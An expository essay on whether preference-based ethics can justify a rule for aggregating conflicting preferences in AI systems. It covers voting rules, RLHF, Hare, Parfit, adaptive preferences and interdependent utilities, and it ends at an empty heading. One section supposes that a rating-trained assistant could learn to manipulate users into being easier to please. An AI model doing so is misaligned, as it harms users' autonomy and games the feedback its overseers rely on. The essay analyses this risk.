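# Can preference-based ethics tell AI systems how to combine conflicting preferences?

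## The question and the terms it needs

Preference-based ethics is a family of moral views which hold that what ultimately matters is whether people get what they prefer. It grew out of utilitarianism, and economists as well as philosophers have done much to develop it. These views bear on artificial intelligence because one AI system often serves or affects many people who want different things from it. Its designers need a way to turn those conflicting preferences into one pattern of behaviour. They can choose a method without justifying it, but it is harder to say whether preference-based ethics can justify one method over the others.

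A small invented case brings out the difficulty. A public library puts an AI assistant on its website. Readers ask it about novels, some of them sexually explicit, and the library has to adopt one policy on requests about the explicit ones. Under Open, the assistant discusses these books as it would any other. Under Warn, it puts a notice about the content first. Under Block, it declines. A hundred people have a stake in the decision, and each of them rates the three policies from 0 to 10:

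| Group | Open | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 people | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 people | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The 40 think a warning is almost as bad as a refusal, while the 35 think it is almost as bad as no restriction. The remaining 25 like the warning best but would be almost as happy with a block.

If the library counts first choices, Open wins with 40, ahead of Block with 35 and Warn with 25. Under the Borda count, each person gives two points to their favourite of the three options, one to the next and none to the last. Warn then wins with 125 points, one from each of 75 people and two from each of the other 25, against 95 for Block and 80 for Open. If the library adds up the ratings, Block wins with 550, against 400 for Open and 365 for Warn. The people and their preferences are the same each time, so the different winners result from the choice of rule.

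Rules for combining preferences can disagree even when all the input is rankings, with no ratings mixed in. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which starts from the head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest one when they form a cycle, puts B first. Where nearly everyone agrees, any sensible rule will find the agreement, so the choice of rule matters only when preferences really conflict, which is also the only time a rule is needed.

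### Preferences, and numbers for them

The hundred people are the library's stakeholders. A stakeholder is anyone whose preferences bear on how an AI system should behave, whether or not they use it, so a parent who never opens the assistant can be one. Conitzer and colleagues use the word for people whom a system will affect and whose preferences its designers would ideally consider. They add that someone might need to represent small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to ask about.

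A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the available options, with ties allowed. Philosophers usually take preferring one thing to another to mean judging it more desirable or more worth choosing, while many economists identify the preference with the choice itself. Either way, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for a proper ordering. It must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options. It must also be transitive, meaning that someone who ranks Open at least as high as Warn, and Warn at least as high as Block, also ranks Open at least as high as Block.

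The standard defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a reader prefers Open to Warn, Warn to Block, and Block to Open. Starting with Block, this reader would swap it for Warn, swap Warn for Open, and then pay a small sum to swap Open for Block. Completeness is easier to doubt, because it is not obvious that a reasonable person must have a view on whether two more literate people in the world are better or worse than two more people who live to sixty. But completeness is a modest requirement when there are only three library policies to compare.

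A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. The numbers need not measure happiness. One of the 35 might want Block on principle and feel no happier for getting it. If the numbers only record the order of preference, then 10, 2, 0 and 3, 2, 1 describe the first group equally well, and the gaps between them mean nothing.

To give the gaps a meaning, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought in lotteries. Offer a member of the first group a choice between Warn for certain and a gamble that yields Open with probability *p* and Block otherwise. Then vary *p* until the person no longer cares which they get. Suppose that happens at *p* = 0.2. Set Open at 10 and Block at 0, and value the gamble at its expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

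0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

Since the person is indifferent between the gamble and Warn, Warn also gets 2. The same procedure gives Warn 1 in the second group if those people are indifferent between Warn and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of Block and a nine-in-ten chance of Open.

The lotteries show that Warn lies a fifth of the way up from Block to Open, but the person doing the measuring chose the 0 and the 10. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant and then adding any constant to each gives numbers that describe the same preferences. For example, multiplying by three and adding five turns 10, 2, 0 into 35, 11, 5, and Warn is still a fifth of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Expected utility therefore determines a person's utility function except for its zero point and unit. It also leaves open whether one person's 10 stands for as strong a preference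 as another's, and Block's total of 550 is meaningful only if that comparison is.

### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or lottery. Examples include counting first choices, the Borda count and adding up ratings. A lottery suits a chatbot better than a parliament because language models already draw their responses from a probability distribution. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question it might be fairer not to give the same answer every time.

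There are many more possible rules for combining preferences than named ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an introduction to the mathematical study of collective decisions, counts them for the simplest cases. Three people who each vote for one of two options can produce eight combinations of votes. A rule has to assign each combination one of three results (the first option, the second, or a tie), so there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Most are silly, such as the rule that always picks the option the majority rejected. But ruling out the silly ones requires a standard for what a rule should do, and choosing a single rule requires much more.

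AI developers already use an aggregation rule, though they seldom deliberately choose one. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of documents. Developers then shape its behaviour, very often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Human annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which scores responses so that the ones annotators preferred tend to score higher. Because each response gets a single score, the reward model has to combine the annotators' judgments somehow when they disagree. Developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to *What Do People Actually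 Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on this method, although they also use others and disclose little about the process. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions both workers who help improve models through "preference selection" and training towards values that the company has written down in a constitution. With a constitution, someone still has to decide whose principles to include.

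Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count in a second way that fits this kind of data well. They define an option's score as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. When the alternative is chosen from the other two policies, Warn scores 62.5 per cent in the library, Block 47.5 and Open 40. These are the earlier points divided by 200, the most any policy could have collected.

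### Utilitarianism in three parts

Utilitarians have the best-known answer to the question of which rule to use: add up, and take the largest total. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams took that doctrine apart in the introduction to a book of essays on it. As Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, analyse it, utilitarianism joins three claims that a person could hold separately:

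- Welfarism: how good a state of affairs is depends only on people's welfare, or their satisfaction, or their getting what they prefer.
- Consequentialism: one should choose actions by the states of affairs that result from them.
- Adding up, which they call sum-ranking: to compare states of affairs, add the individual welfares or utilities and compare the totals.

The library example shows how much each part contributes. Someone who thinks readers have a right to ask about any lawful book, whatever the totals, rejects welfarism. Someone else may accept welfarism and consequentialism but judge each policy by how well the worst-off person fares. On the ratings above, the worst-off person gets 0 under Open and Block and 1 under Warn, so Warn wins regardless of Block's 550 points.

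In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome describes one of the positions in between, popular among welfare economists, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Its supporters put each person's wellbeing through a function that flattens out as wellbeing rises, then add the results. If we treat the ratings as wellbeing and use square roots, Block still beats Warn, but by about 181 to 171 instead of 550 to 365. A function that flattens more sharply would put Warn ahead.

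Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should do what most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, each counted equally. The economist John Harsanyi, who defends it in a chapter of the same book, contrasts it with two older views. The nineteenth-century utilitarians measured utility by pleasure and pain, and the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore by mental states valuable in themselves, such as those that come with friendship or the appreciation of art. These views can differ from preference utilitarianism over a member of the 35 who will never learn what the assistant told other readers. If only pleasure and pain count, the library can ignore this person, whom neither policy will please or hurt. A preference utilitarian has to count the person's preference, at least until someone gives a reason to leave it out. Harsanyi takes the average of people's utilities where others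 take the sum, but with a fixed number of people both give the same ranking: 5.5 for Block, 4 for Open and 3.65 for Warn.

So preference utilitarianism adds up preference satisfaction instead of pleasure. Broome lists classical utilitarianism's claim about pleasure separately from its claim about addition. Someone can believe that only preference satisfaction matters and still ask why we should add it up.

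Sen and Williams also object that adding loses track of who gets what. They compare the place of persons in utilitarianism to that of individual petrol tanks in a study of a nation's petrol consumption. In the library's case, nobody could tell from the figure of 550 that 40 people got the policy they liked least. They also point out that utilitarianism, used as a theory of public choice, assumes that a single agent decides for everybody, but one might first ask whether there should be such an agent. The library could instead let each reader choose a setting, which would suit readers who care only about their own screen. The conflict would remain for those who object to what the assistant tells other people.

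### What would make a method principled

Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to stop combining feedback in an ad hoc way and to draw on social choice theory, the field that studies aggregation rules. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which rule to apply, and that each of these is a moral decision that can look technical. The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Social choice theory is very good for working out what a rule does, and a designer who ignores it will make avoidable mistakes. But even a full account of the library's three rules could still leave it without a reason to use one of them.

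A method deserves to be called principled, and not merely chosen, if it passes four tests:

1. It gives determinate answers in the cases where people need them.
2. It follows from the reason why preferences matter.
3. It does not rest on an arbitrary convention.
4. People can use it with information they can actually obtain.

Each of these rules out something that might otherwise look acceptable. Hardly anyone would object to a rule that the library should prefer one policy to another only when everyone does. But that rule doesn't settle any of the three comparisons, because people split 60 to 40 for Warn over Open, 60 to 40 for Block over Open, and 65 to 35 for Warn over Block. Letting the first person on the membership register decide would be determinate and take very little effort, but nothing about the importance of preferences singles out that person. As for convention, each of the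 three groups has a 10 and a 0 in its row. Those scores are informative if they reflect how strongly people feel, but if they only reflect the form people filled in, Block wins because of the form.

The demand for obtainable information is stricter than it may appear. Harsanyi wants to count the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and he concedes that reliable information about these will often be missing. Sen and Williams add that some institution has to collect this information, and that it will itself form and alter the preferences it studies. Rankings are easier to obtain than strengths of preference, so the Borda count, which uses only rankings, has an advantage over the sum of utilities, regardless of which is fairer.

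The hardest thing to check is whether a method follows from the reason preferences matter, because people who agree that they matter may disagree about why. If preferences matter because people benefit from getting what they prefer, then a strong preference seems to deserve more weight than a weak one, and the library has reason to look at the ratings. If they matter because each person has an equal claim to a say in what the library does, it is much less clear why the 35 should get more of a say by caring more.

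## Why preferences count, and which ones

The 35 people who want the library to block explicit novels have an obvious reason to ask for the block, but it is less obvious that the librarian has a reason to provide it. The librarian may think the wish prudish and may never meet the people who have it. Preference utilitarians believe the wish counts anyway, so they need to explain how one person's preference can give someone else a reason to act.

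### Putting oneself in everyone's place

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the most ambitious explanation, and the collection that Sen and Williams edited contains a short version of it. Hare started from the meaning of moral words and tried to do without moral intuitions. The argument has four steps:

1. A moral judgment is a prescription. Someone who sincerely judges that the library ought to block the novels is calling on the library to do so.
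2. A moral judgment is also universal. It covers every situation exactly like this one, whichever position in it the speaker occupies.
3. I therefore have to consider what I want the library to do for me in each affected person's position. Being in that position includes having that person's desires in place of mine.
4. Since I might be in any of these positions, I must give equal weight to equal desires. I do that by satisfying people's desires as far as possible in total.

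Hare borrows an image from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which a person chooses as if they were going to occupy each affected person's situation in turn, in random order. A librarian who does this will spend 35 turns wanting a block. The librarian's own opinion of prudes still counts, but only for the one turn spent as the librarian. Hare adds that the desires that count are the ones people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused about their own interests.

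Philosophers have challenged every step of Hare's argument. They object to the idea that moral judgments are prescriptions because people sometimes sincerely believe they ought to do something and feel no inclination to do it. Universality is harder to deny, but it doesn't establish as much as Hare needs. For example, the principle that adults may ask about any lawful book applies to everyone in every position, and the librarian could follow it without counting anyone's preferences.

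Most of the difficulty in Hare's argument lies in the step where I adopt other people's desires as my own. I may know that if I became a compulsive gambler, I would want money for the next bet, and still hope now that nobody would give it to me. So what I would want in that position can differ from what I now want to happen if I am ever in it, and Hare's argument requires the two to match.

They are least likely to match when people have ideals. Hare treats an ideal as one more desire, which counts only as the desire of whoever has it. So if a Nazi wanted a world without Jews intensely enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, the Nazi ought to prevail. Hare accepts this implication, but replies that nobody is likely to have so intense a desire, and that ordinary moral convictions are unreliable about fantastic cases because people developed them for ordinary ones. He is surely right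 that no actual Nazi had such a desire. But opponents of Nazism think the Nazi ideal should not have counted at all, and Hare's reply does not answer that objection.

The political philosopher John Rawls objected to adding up people's preferences. If I take over everyone's desires and let the stronger ones win, he argued, I treat many people as though they were one. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value based on preference"), replies that even one person's aims can't always be combined this way. Someone torn between an ambition and a friendship can't decide just by comparing how strong the two urges are. Other people's preferences could likewise remain separate considerations after I have taken them over. This is a good answer to Rawls, but if the preferences stay separate, taking them over doesn't require me to add them up.

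Peter Singer, who studied under Hare, used a simpler version of the argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979). People start out caring about their own interests. To think ethically, Singer argues, they must accept that these interests don't matter more just because they are theirs. Extending the same concern to everyone affected leads to a utilitarian position that includes animals, since a pig has an interest in not suffering. Singer grants that principles about rights or justice can also be universal, but he treats utilitarianism as a minimal first position and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add to it. One objection is that someone who starts with a promise to keep, rather than interests to pursue, will reach a different position by universalising. Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for a version based on pleasure and pain.

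Hare and Singer establish that a librarian who claims to be making a moral decision can't ignore the 35 merely because their wish isn't the librarian's own. We need further premises to decide how much weight the wish deserves and whether weights can be added together.

### Satisfying a preference, or bringing about its object

Rabinowicz and his Uppsala colleague Jan Österberg noticed that preference utilitarianism is ambiguous about what has value. Suppose people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. On the satisfaction reading, which Österberg defends, the satisfaction of their preference has value. On the object reading, which Rabinowicz thinks is better, the forest's survival has value because people prefer it.

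Van Roojen (1996), reviewing the two philosophers' joint paper, observes that the satisfaction and object readings lead to different advice whenever people in the imagined situation want different things than people in the real one do. Suppose a logging company could run a campaign that left nobody caring about the forest, and then cut it down. On the satisfaction reading, cutting down the forest would frustrate no preference that anyone still had. On the object reading, we judge the imagined future by the preferences people actually have. If they want the forest to survive even in a future where nobody cares about it, its loss would be bad.

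The choice of reading also matters when someone creates a preference in order to satisfy it. For example, a pill might give you a strong wish for a certain pebble to lie on the left side of a beach, where it already lies. On the satisfaction reading, taking the pill makes the world better if nothing else changes, because it produces a satisfied preference. On the object reading, taking the pill adds nothing. Nobody now cares about the pebble, and even someone who took the pill would value the pebble's position, which is the same with or without the pill.

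Rabinowicz's other arguments appeal to what it is like to want something. Someone who is curious about relativity wants to understand it, and need not also want, as a separate goal, to have a satisfied desire. And if people cared only about having their preferences satisfied, they would have no preferences to satisfy, a point Rabinowicz adapts from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, reaches a similar conclusion about what is good for a person. The two readings may agree on how well off everyone is, but people can make a thing good for themselves by caring about it only on the object reading. On the other reading, satisfied desire is good for them whether or not they care about having satisfied desires.

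However, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argue that the object reading is not a form of utilitarianism, because it uses preferences only to determine which things are valuable, so a world with no one in it could be full of value. Van Roojen raises the same doubt. If they are right, preference utilitarians must either tie value to people's welfare and accept the pebble pill, or reject the pill and weaken the link between value and welfare.

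A defender of the satisfaction reading might say that the logging company does frustrate a preference, the one people had before the campaign. But counting preferences that nobody still has also causes problems. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* describes Tom, who is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents. Tom is indifferent, but his sister once strongly opposed a sale and now mildly favours one. If past preferences count in proportion to their strength, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister's current preference to satisfy one she has dropped. In a more extreme case, an empty world that happens to match the wishes of its dead inhabitants could be better than a world of people enjoying themselves.

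Tom could avoid this result by counting only the satisfaction that people experience. But he would then also have to ignore a parent's wish for her daughters to be happy whether or not she ever hears of it, and such preferences are among those people hold most firmly. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks past preferences create much the same problem on the object reading, and sees no solution that a utilitarian could accept.

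### Reasons from what is wanted

Both readings assume that preferences are a source of value. Many philosophers think that preferences are instead a response to value. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories, on which all of a person's reasons for acting come from desires or aims, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts that make something worth achieving. Parfit accepts a value-based theory. On this view, if understanding relativity is worthwhile, that fact gives a curious person a reason both to want to understand it and to study it. The desire is a response to that reason and does not add to it. T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view and thinks that having a desire largely consists in seeing something as a reason.

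The best-known argument on this side is Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. If a bare disposition were enough to create a reason, he would have a reason to switch them on, but Quinn thinks he plainly has none. Parfit also argues that everyone has a reason now to avoid agony next year, even someone who doesn't care now about next year and wouldn't come to care after informed reflection.

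Still, desires do seem to make a difference in some cases. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2010) describes Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at a party tonight is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the only difference between them is what they like. Parfit can say that Ronnie's reason comes from the pleasure he will have. But in *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) finds that neither Parfit's nor Scanlon's attempt to explain matters of taste through pleasure and pain is a successful alternative to explaining them through desire.

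Schroeder defends a less crude desire-based theory. The dancing is Ronnie's reason, and his desire is a background condition that explains why it is a reason for him. Schroeder also denies that a reason's weight is simply proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so some desires may create reasons with hardly any weight. On such a view, Quinn's man could have a reason to turn on radios, but only a negligible one. This conclusion is stranger than Quinn's, but much less strange than saying the man should spend his day turning on radios.

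For the librarian, the two sides differ less than one would expect. On Parfit's theory, the strength of a reason depends on how good the desired outcome would be, not on how intensely the 35 want a block. Parfit allows that a frustrated wish can cause distress, but then the distress gives the reason, not the wish. On Schroeder's theory, the intensity of a desire does not determine the weight of a reason either. Ronnie's love of dancing explains a reason that *Ronnie* has, but it does not by itself give the host a reason to put on music, unless the host cares about Ronnie or some reason applies to everyone. A desire-based theory of reasons therefore does not establish preference utilitarianism on its own, because it still needs an argument like Hare's to get from one person's desire to another person's reason.

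### Which of a person's preferences

A librarian who accepts that preferences count must still decide which ones, because one person's preferences can conflict. Suppose a library member always picks the version without notices when she uses the assistant herself. Her revealed preference, the one her choices indicate, is for Open. Her stated preference, the one she gives in the library's survey, is for Warn, because she believes that notices keep young teenagers away from the explicit books. If she learned that notices attract them, she would want Block, which is her informed preference. Her welfare preference, which considers only her own good, is for Open. Her all-things-considered preference takes in everything she cares about, including the teenagers. It is for Warn now and would be for Block if she were better informed. It also includes an external preference, because she cares about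 what other people read.

Economists have liked revealed preferences because anyone can observe a choice. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, explains why observation is not enough for ethics. In his example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia, and medication A is the best treatment. Ron asks for medication B because he mistakenly believes it is best, but B would be quite ineffective. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts, is for A. Harsanyi counts the informed preference because it is still Ron's own, without the effects of his factual mistake.

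Addiction is a harder case, because an addict may enjoy the drug and dread withdrawal while knowing that the habit threatens his health, work and family. Harsanyi would accept the addict's own careful judgment. If the addict concludes after reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and seriously wants to stop, then stopping is his real preference even if he keeps giving in. If he reflects and decides to continue, that decision stands too. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Most patients would choose otherwise, but Freud's choice was informed.

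Harsanyi excludes some preferences as spurious even when the person holding them has the facts right. Examples are a neurotic compulsion to wash one's hands repeatedly and tastes that people talk themselves into because of fashion. Excluding these preferences goes beyond correcting factual mistakes, because someone has to judge which preferences are spurious and which are real.

### Sour grapes

A person can also be well informed and want too little. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, calls such preferences adaptive. People come to want less of what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. If only preference satisfaction counts, the fox is no worse off for going without the grapes.

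Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer would rather stay in the country, moves to the city anyway, and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, in which case his later preference is better informed and deserves more weight, or he may just have got used to it. If his old preference would return when he moved back, the change was probably adaptation, because people tend to keep what they have learned. When preferences simply follow surroundings, using them to rank country against city gives opposite answers before and after the move.

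Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people before it were content with little, and that it gave them more goods but made them want more still, leaving them more frustrated. He also supposes that nobody afterwards wanted to go back. A utilitarian who works only with preference orderings cannot say whether this was an improvement, since people preferred the old life while they had it and the new one afterwards. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction must conclude that the change was for the worse. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. The change had released people from adaptive preferences, and he denies that the smallest loss of satisfaction must always outweigh the largest gain in the autonomy of people's wants. If it did, he suggests, society could solve its problems with large doses of tranquillisers.

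It is easier to say that some preferences are adaptive than to identify them. Elster offers partial tests. If people want something and know that they are free to do without it, then a lack of alternatives can't be what made them want it. It is also suspicious if a change in what people can get reverses their ranking of other things. A fox who can't reach the grapes may stop wanting them, but that shouldn't make him start preferring strawberries to raspberries. Elster admits that he has no general criterion for an autonomous want.

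One objection to all these corrections is that at some point the adviser stops serving the person's preferences and substitutes someone else's. How far this is true depends on what the correction relies on. The objection is weak in Ron's case because the corrected preference follows from an aim he already has. He wants to recover, A will cure him and B won't, and he would presumably change his request as soon as he heard the facts. The addict has two sets of aims, but Harsanyi lets him decide between them.

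The objection is much stronger for adaptive preferences. A woman who has never been allowed to read novels may know that they exist and still not want any. To find out what she would want otherwise, one would have to imagine her with a different past, which would make her in important respects a different woman. Elster notices something similar about his labourers. If people spent every second year in the countryside, they would choose between town and country with more knowledge but have less character of their own. In another chapter of the same book, Harsanyi asks what people would prefer in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Someone has to decide which state of mind that is, and their own values would very likely affect the answer.

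van Roojen suggests one motive for idealising: we treat people's preferences as evidence about what is valuable, and the evidence is better when they are informed and thinking clearly. That makes good sense of the practice, but it comes close to Parfit's view, on which the value was there before anyone preferred it. Someone who thinks that preferences are the source of value has to justify each correction by something the person already cares about. This allows the doctor to give Ron A. It does not allow a librarian to decide that the 35 would want Open if only they had been raised differently.

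### AI systems that change what people want

An AI system that talks to people every day can change their preferences, so there is no fixed set to measure and serve. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) points out that AI systems can recommend, persuade and rearrange people's options while responding to what people want. People's choices are then not always independent evidence of their welfare, and a system could become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow. The paper is a conceptual review and does not measure how often this happens. Ruan treats the problem as one reason to replace preference satisfaction with people's ability to flourish as the final standard for judging economies.

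The logical problem exists even if the effect is currently small. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke explains that we can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing it to fit the facts. Suppose the library's assistant could persuade the 35 to adopt the ratings of the 40. The total for Open would rise from 400 to 750, well above Block's present 550. If we take the ratings at face value, the library would achieve more satisfaction by persuading the 35 than by giving them the block they asked for. A persuasive enough assistant could even get all hundred people to rate any one of the policies at 10, which would give that policy a total of 1,000. Adding up satisfaction would then give the library no reason to choose one policy over another.

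An AI assistant could learn to make its users easier to please without anyone intending it. Elster considers the idea that oppressed people are content with little because their contentment suits their rulers. He replies that the benefit to the rulers does not explain the contentment, which comes from the subjects' own need to escape frustration. When an assistant is trained on user ratings, however, the benefit of having contented users can explain why it makes them content with less. If developers adjust the assistant towards whatever earns high ratings, behaviour that makes users easier to please can raise the score just as better answers can, and the training will reinforce both.

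The object reading offers some protection. Block still beats Open after the persuasion when judged by the ratings people have now, so the library gains nothing by changing their minds. But a library that always judged by today's preferences would also have to ignore what its readers learn. Zinke argues that it sometimes does seem right to satisfy people by changing their preferences, and an assistant isn't being sinister when it accurately describes a novel to someone who had misjudged it.

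So the library would need to know how a preference changed, as well as what it changed into. Suppose some of the 35 drop their objection because the assistant described the books accurately, and others because it wore them down with repeated suggestions. Both groups may now give Open a 10, so the library couldn't tell them apart by their ratings.

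## Preferences about other people's lives and preferences

A rating also leaves out what a preference is about. One of the 35 may give Block a 10 because she doesn't want to come across explicit passages herself, and another because he dislikes the thought of his neighbours reading them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out this difference in 1977. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it by saying that a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Preferences about what other people are like also count as external, since the man may object to his neighbours' tastes as much as to their reading.

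### Four kinds of external preference

People can want at least four different things for one another, and a library could meet all of them:

| What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|
| That someone else fares well or badly | A mother wants her anxious teenage son to be happy |
| That someone else acts in a certain way | A man wants his neighbour not to read explicit novels |
| That someone else's preferences are satisfied or frustrated | A volunteer wants the regular readers to get whichever policy they prefer |
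| That someone else has different preferences | A teacher wishes her pupils had more taste for poetry |

Wanting people to fare well and wanting them to get what they want usually lead to the same choices. The two conflict in the case of Ron, the patient who asked for the medicine that wouldn't cure him. A friend who wants Ron to be well hopes the doctor will refuse, while a friend who wants him to have his way hopes the doctor will agree. A preference about how others behave can be independent of both. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more for Ms B not to read it. Mr A need not wish Ms B harm, and may believe he is protecting her.

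The volunteer and the teacher have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about preferences. Philosophers more often use the phrase for people's attitudes to their own desires, because those are the subject of the best-known discussion, by Harry Frankfurt in 1971. Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A novelist who wants to feel a gambler's craving so that she can write about it has a second-order desire. She has no second-order volition in favour of the craving, however, because she doesn't want it to make her gamble. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions at all a wanton.

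The desires Frankfurt describes can matter a great deal to the person who has them. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would come to want what bankers want. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, Paul now gives 0.8 to remaining a struggling artist and 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's preferences. After the change, he would give the banker's life a 1. Paul's resistance to business school is a higher-order preference, but a personal one, because it concerns only his own life. If his father wanted him to acquire a banker's preferences, the father's preference would be higher-order and external. Mr A's wish about Ms B's reading is external but not higher-order, because it concerns something she does.

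### A model of mutual concern

Economists often model people's concern for one another by splitting each person's utility into two parts. The personal part, *v*, measures how well an outcome satisfies the person's preferences about their own life. The other part is the sum of other people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that is positive for goodwill and negative for ill will. These weights are meaningful only if everyone's utility is on the same scale, so we assume for now that it is.

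With many people it is convenient to write all the equations at once:

u = v + Au

Here u and v are lists of everyone's utilities and personal parts. A is a table of weights, in which each row shows how much one person cares about each of the others. Subtracting Au from both sides gives (I − A)u = v, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If I − A has an inverse, we can solve for the utilities:

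u = (I − A)⁻¹v

Take three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo. Ada and Ben each put a weight of 0.5 on Cleo, and Cleo cares only about her own life:

- Ada: u₁ = v₁ + 0.5u₃
- Ben: u₂ = v₂ + 0.5u₃
- Cleo: u₃ = v₃

These add up to a total utility of v₁ + v₂ + 2v₃. Cleo's life counts twice, once through her own utility and half through each of Ada's and Ben's. A benefit worth 3 to her adds as much to the total as a benefit worth 6 to Ada. If Ada and Ben dislike Cleo instead, and each put a weight of −0.5 on her, the total is v₁ + v₂, so nothing that happens to Cleo changes it. If they each put a weight of −1 on her, the total is v₁ + v₂ − v₃, and a utilitarian who counts all these preferences has a reason to make her life worse.

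When two people care about each other, a gain to one also passes back and forth between them. Suppose Ada and Ben each give the other's utility a weight of 0.5, and something good raises the personal part of Ada's utility by 1. Ben's utility then rises by 0.5 because hers has risen, hers rises by another 0.25 because his has, and so on. Ada gains 4/3 altogether and Ben 2/3, for a total of 2. Each of them therefore counts twice as much as someone who cares about nobody else.

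The model fits the volunteer's wish well, since the volunteer wants the readers to get whatever they want. It fits Mr A's wish badly, because his wish depends on what Ms B reads and not on her utility. We could put the wish into his *v*, but then *v* would no longer be purely personal. The teacher's wish for her pupils doesn't fit at all, since the model takes everyone's personal preferences as given. To represent it, we would need options that specify both what happens and what people would then want, like the ones Voorhoeve uses for Paul.

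### Where the model breaks down

Suppose Ada wants only what Ben wants, and Ben wants only what Ada wants. Then u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁, and any two equal numbers solve both equations. They could both favour Open or both favour Block. Asking them wouldn't help a librarian choose, because each would defer to the other.

Suppose Ada still wants whatever Ben wants, but Ben wants the reverse of whatever Ada wants. Then u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = −u₁, and the only solution is zero for both, whatever the library does. If Ada preferred Open to Block, Ben would prefer Block to Open, and then Ada would have to prefer Block too. Their preferences are consistent only if both are indifferent to everything. In this case I − A does have an inverse, so finding one does not guarantee a useful answer.

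*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2020) collects further failures from earlier work by economists. If each of two people has a utility equal to the other's plus 1, there is no solution, because each number would have to be larger than the other. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, one with both at 0 and one with both at 1. If two people each put a weight of 2 on the other, there is exactly one solution, but its signs are reversed. Something worth 1 to each of them personally leaves both with a utility of −1, although each likes it and wishes the other well. The economist David Pearce explained that this happens because the effects of a change grow as they pass between the two people. If Ada's personal part falls by 1, Ben's utility falls by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and so on.

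Echoes always die away if each person's weights on others, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) studies more general conditions of this kind, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. The less-than-1 condition is stricter than necessary. If a mother puts a weight of 1.5 on her daughter and the daughter puts only 0.2 on her, the echoes still die away, because an effect shrinks to 0.3 of its size each time it passes from one to the other and back.

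Another solution is to let people care only about the personal parts of others' utilities, so that u = v + Av. Ray and Vohra trace a similar two-level approach to the economist Paul Samuelson. People's utilities then no longer depend on each other, so there is always exactly one answer. But if Ada cares about Ben in this way, she cares about his own comfort and not about his hopes for his children, which is a strange way to care about a father. Cleo would also still count twice, because Ada's and Ben's concern for her was never circular.

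### Whether popular people count twice

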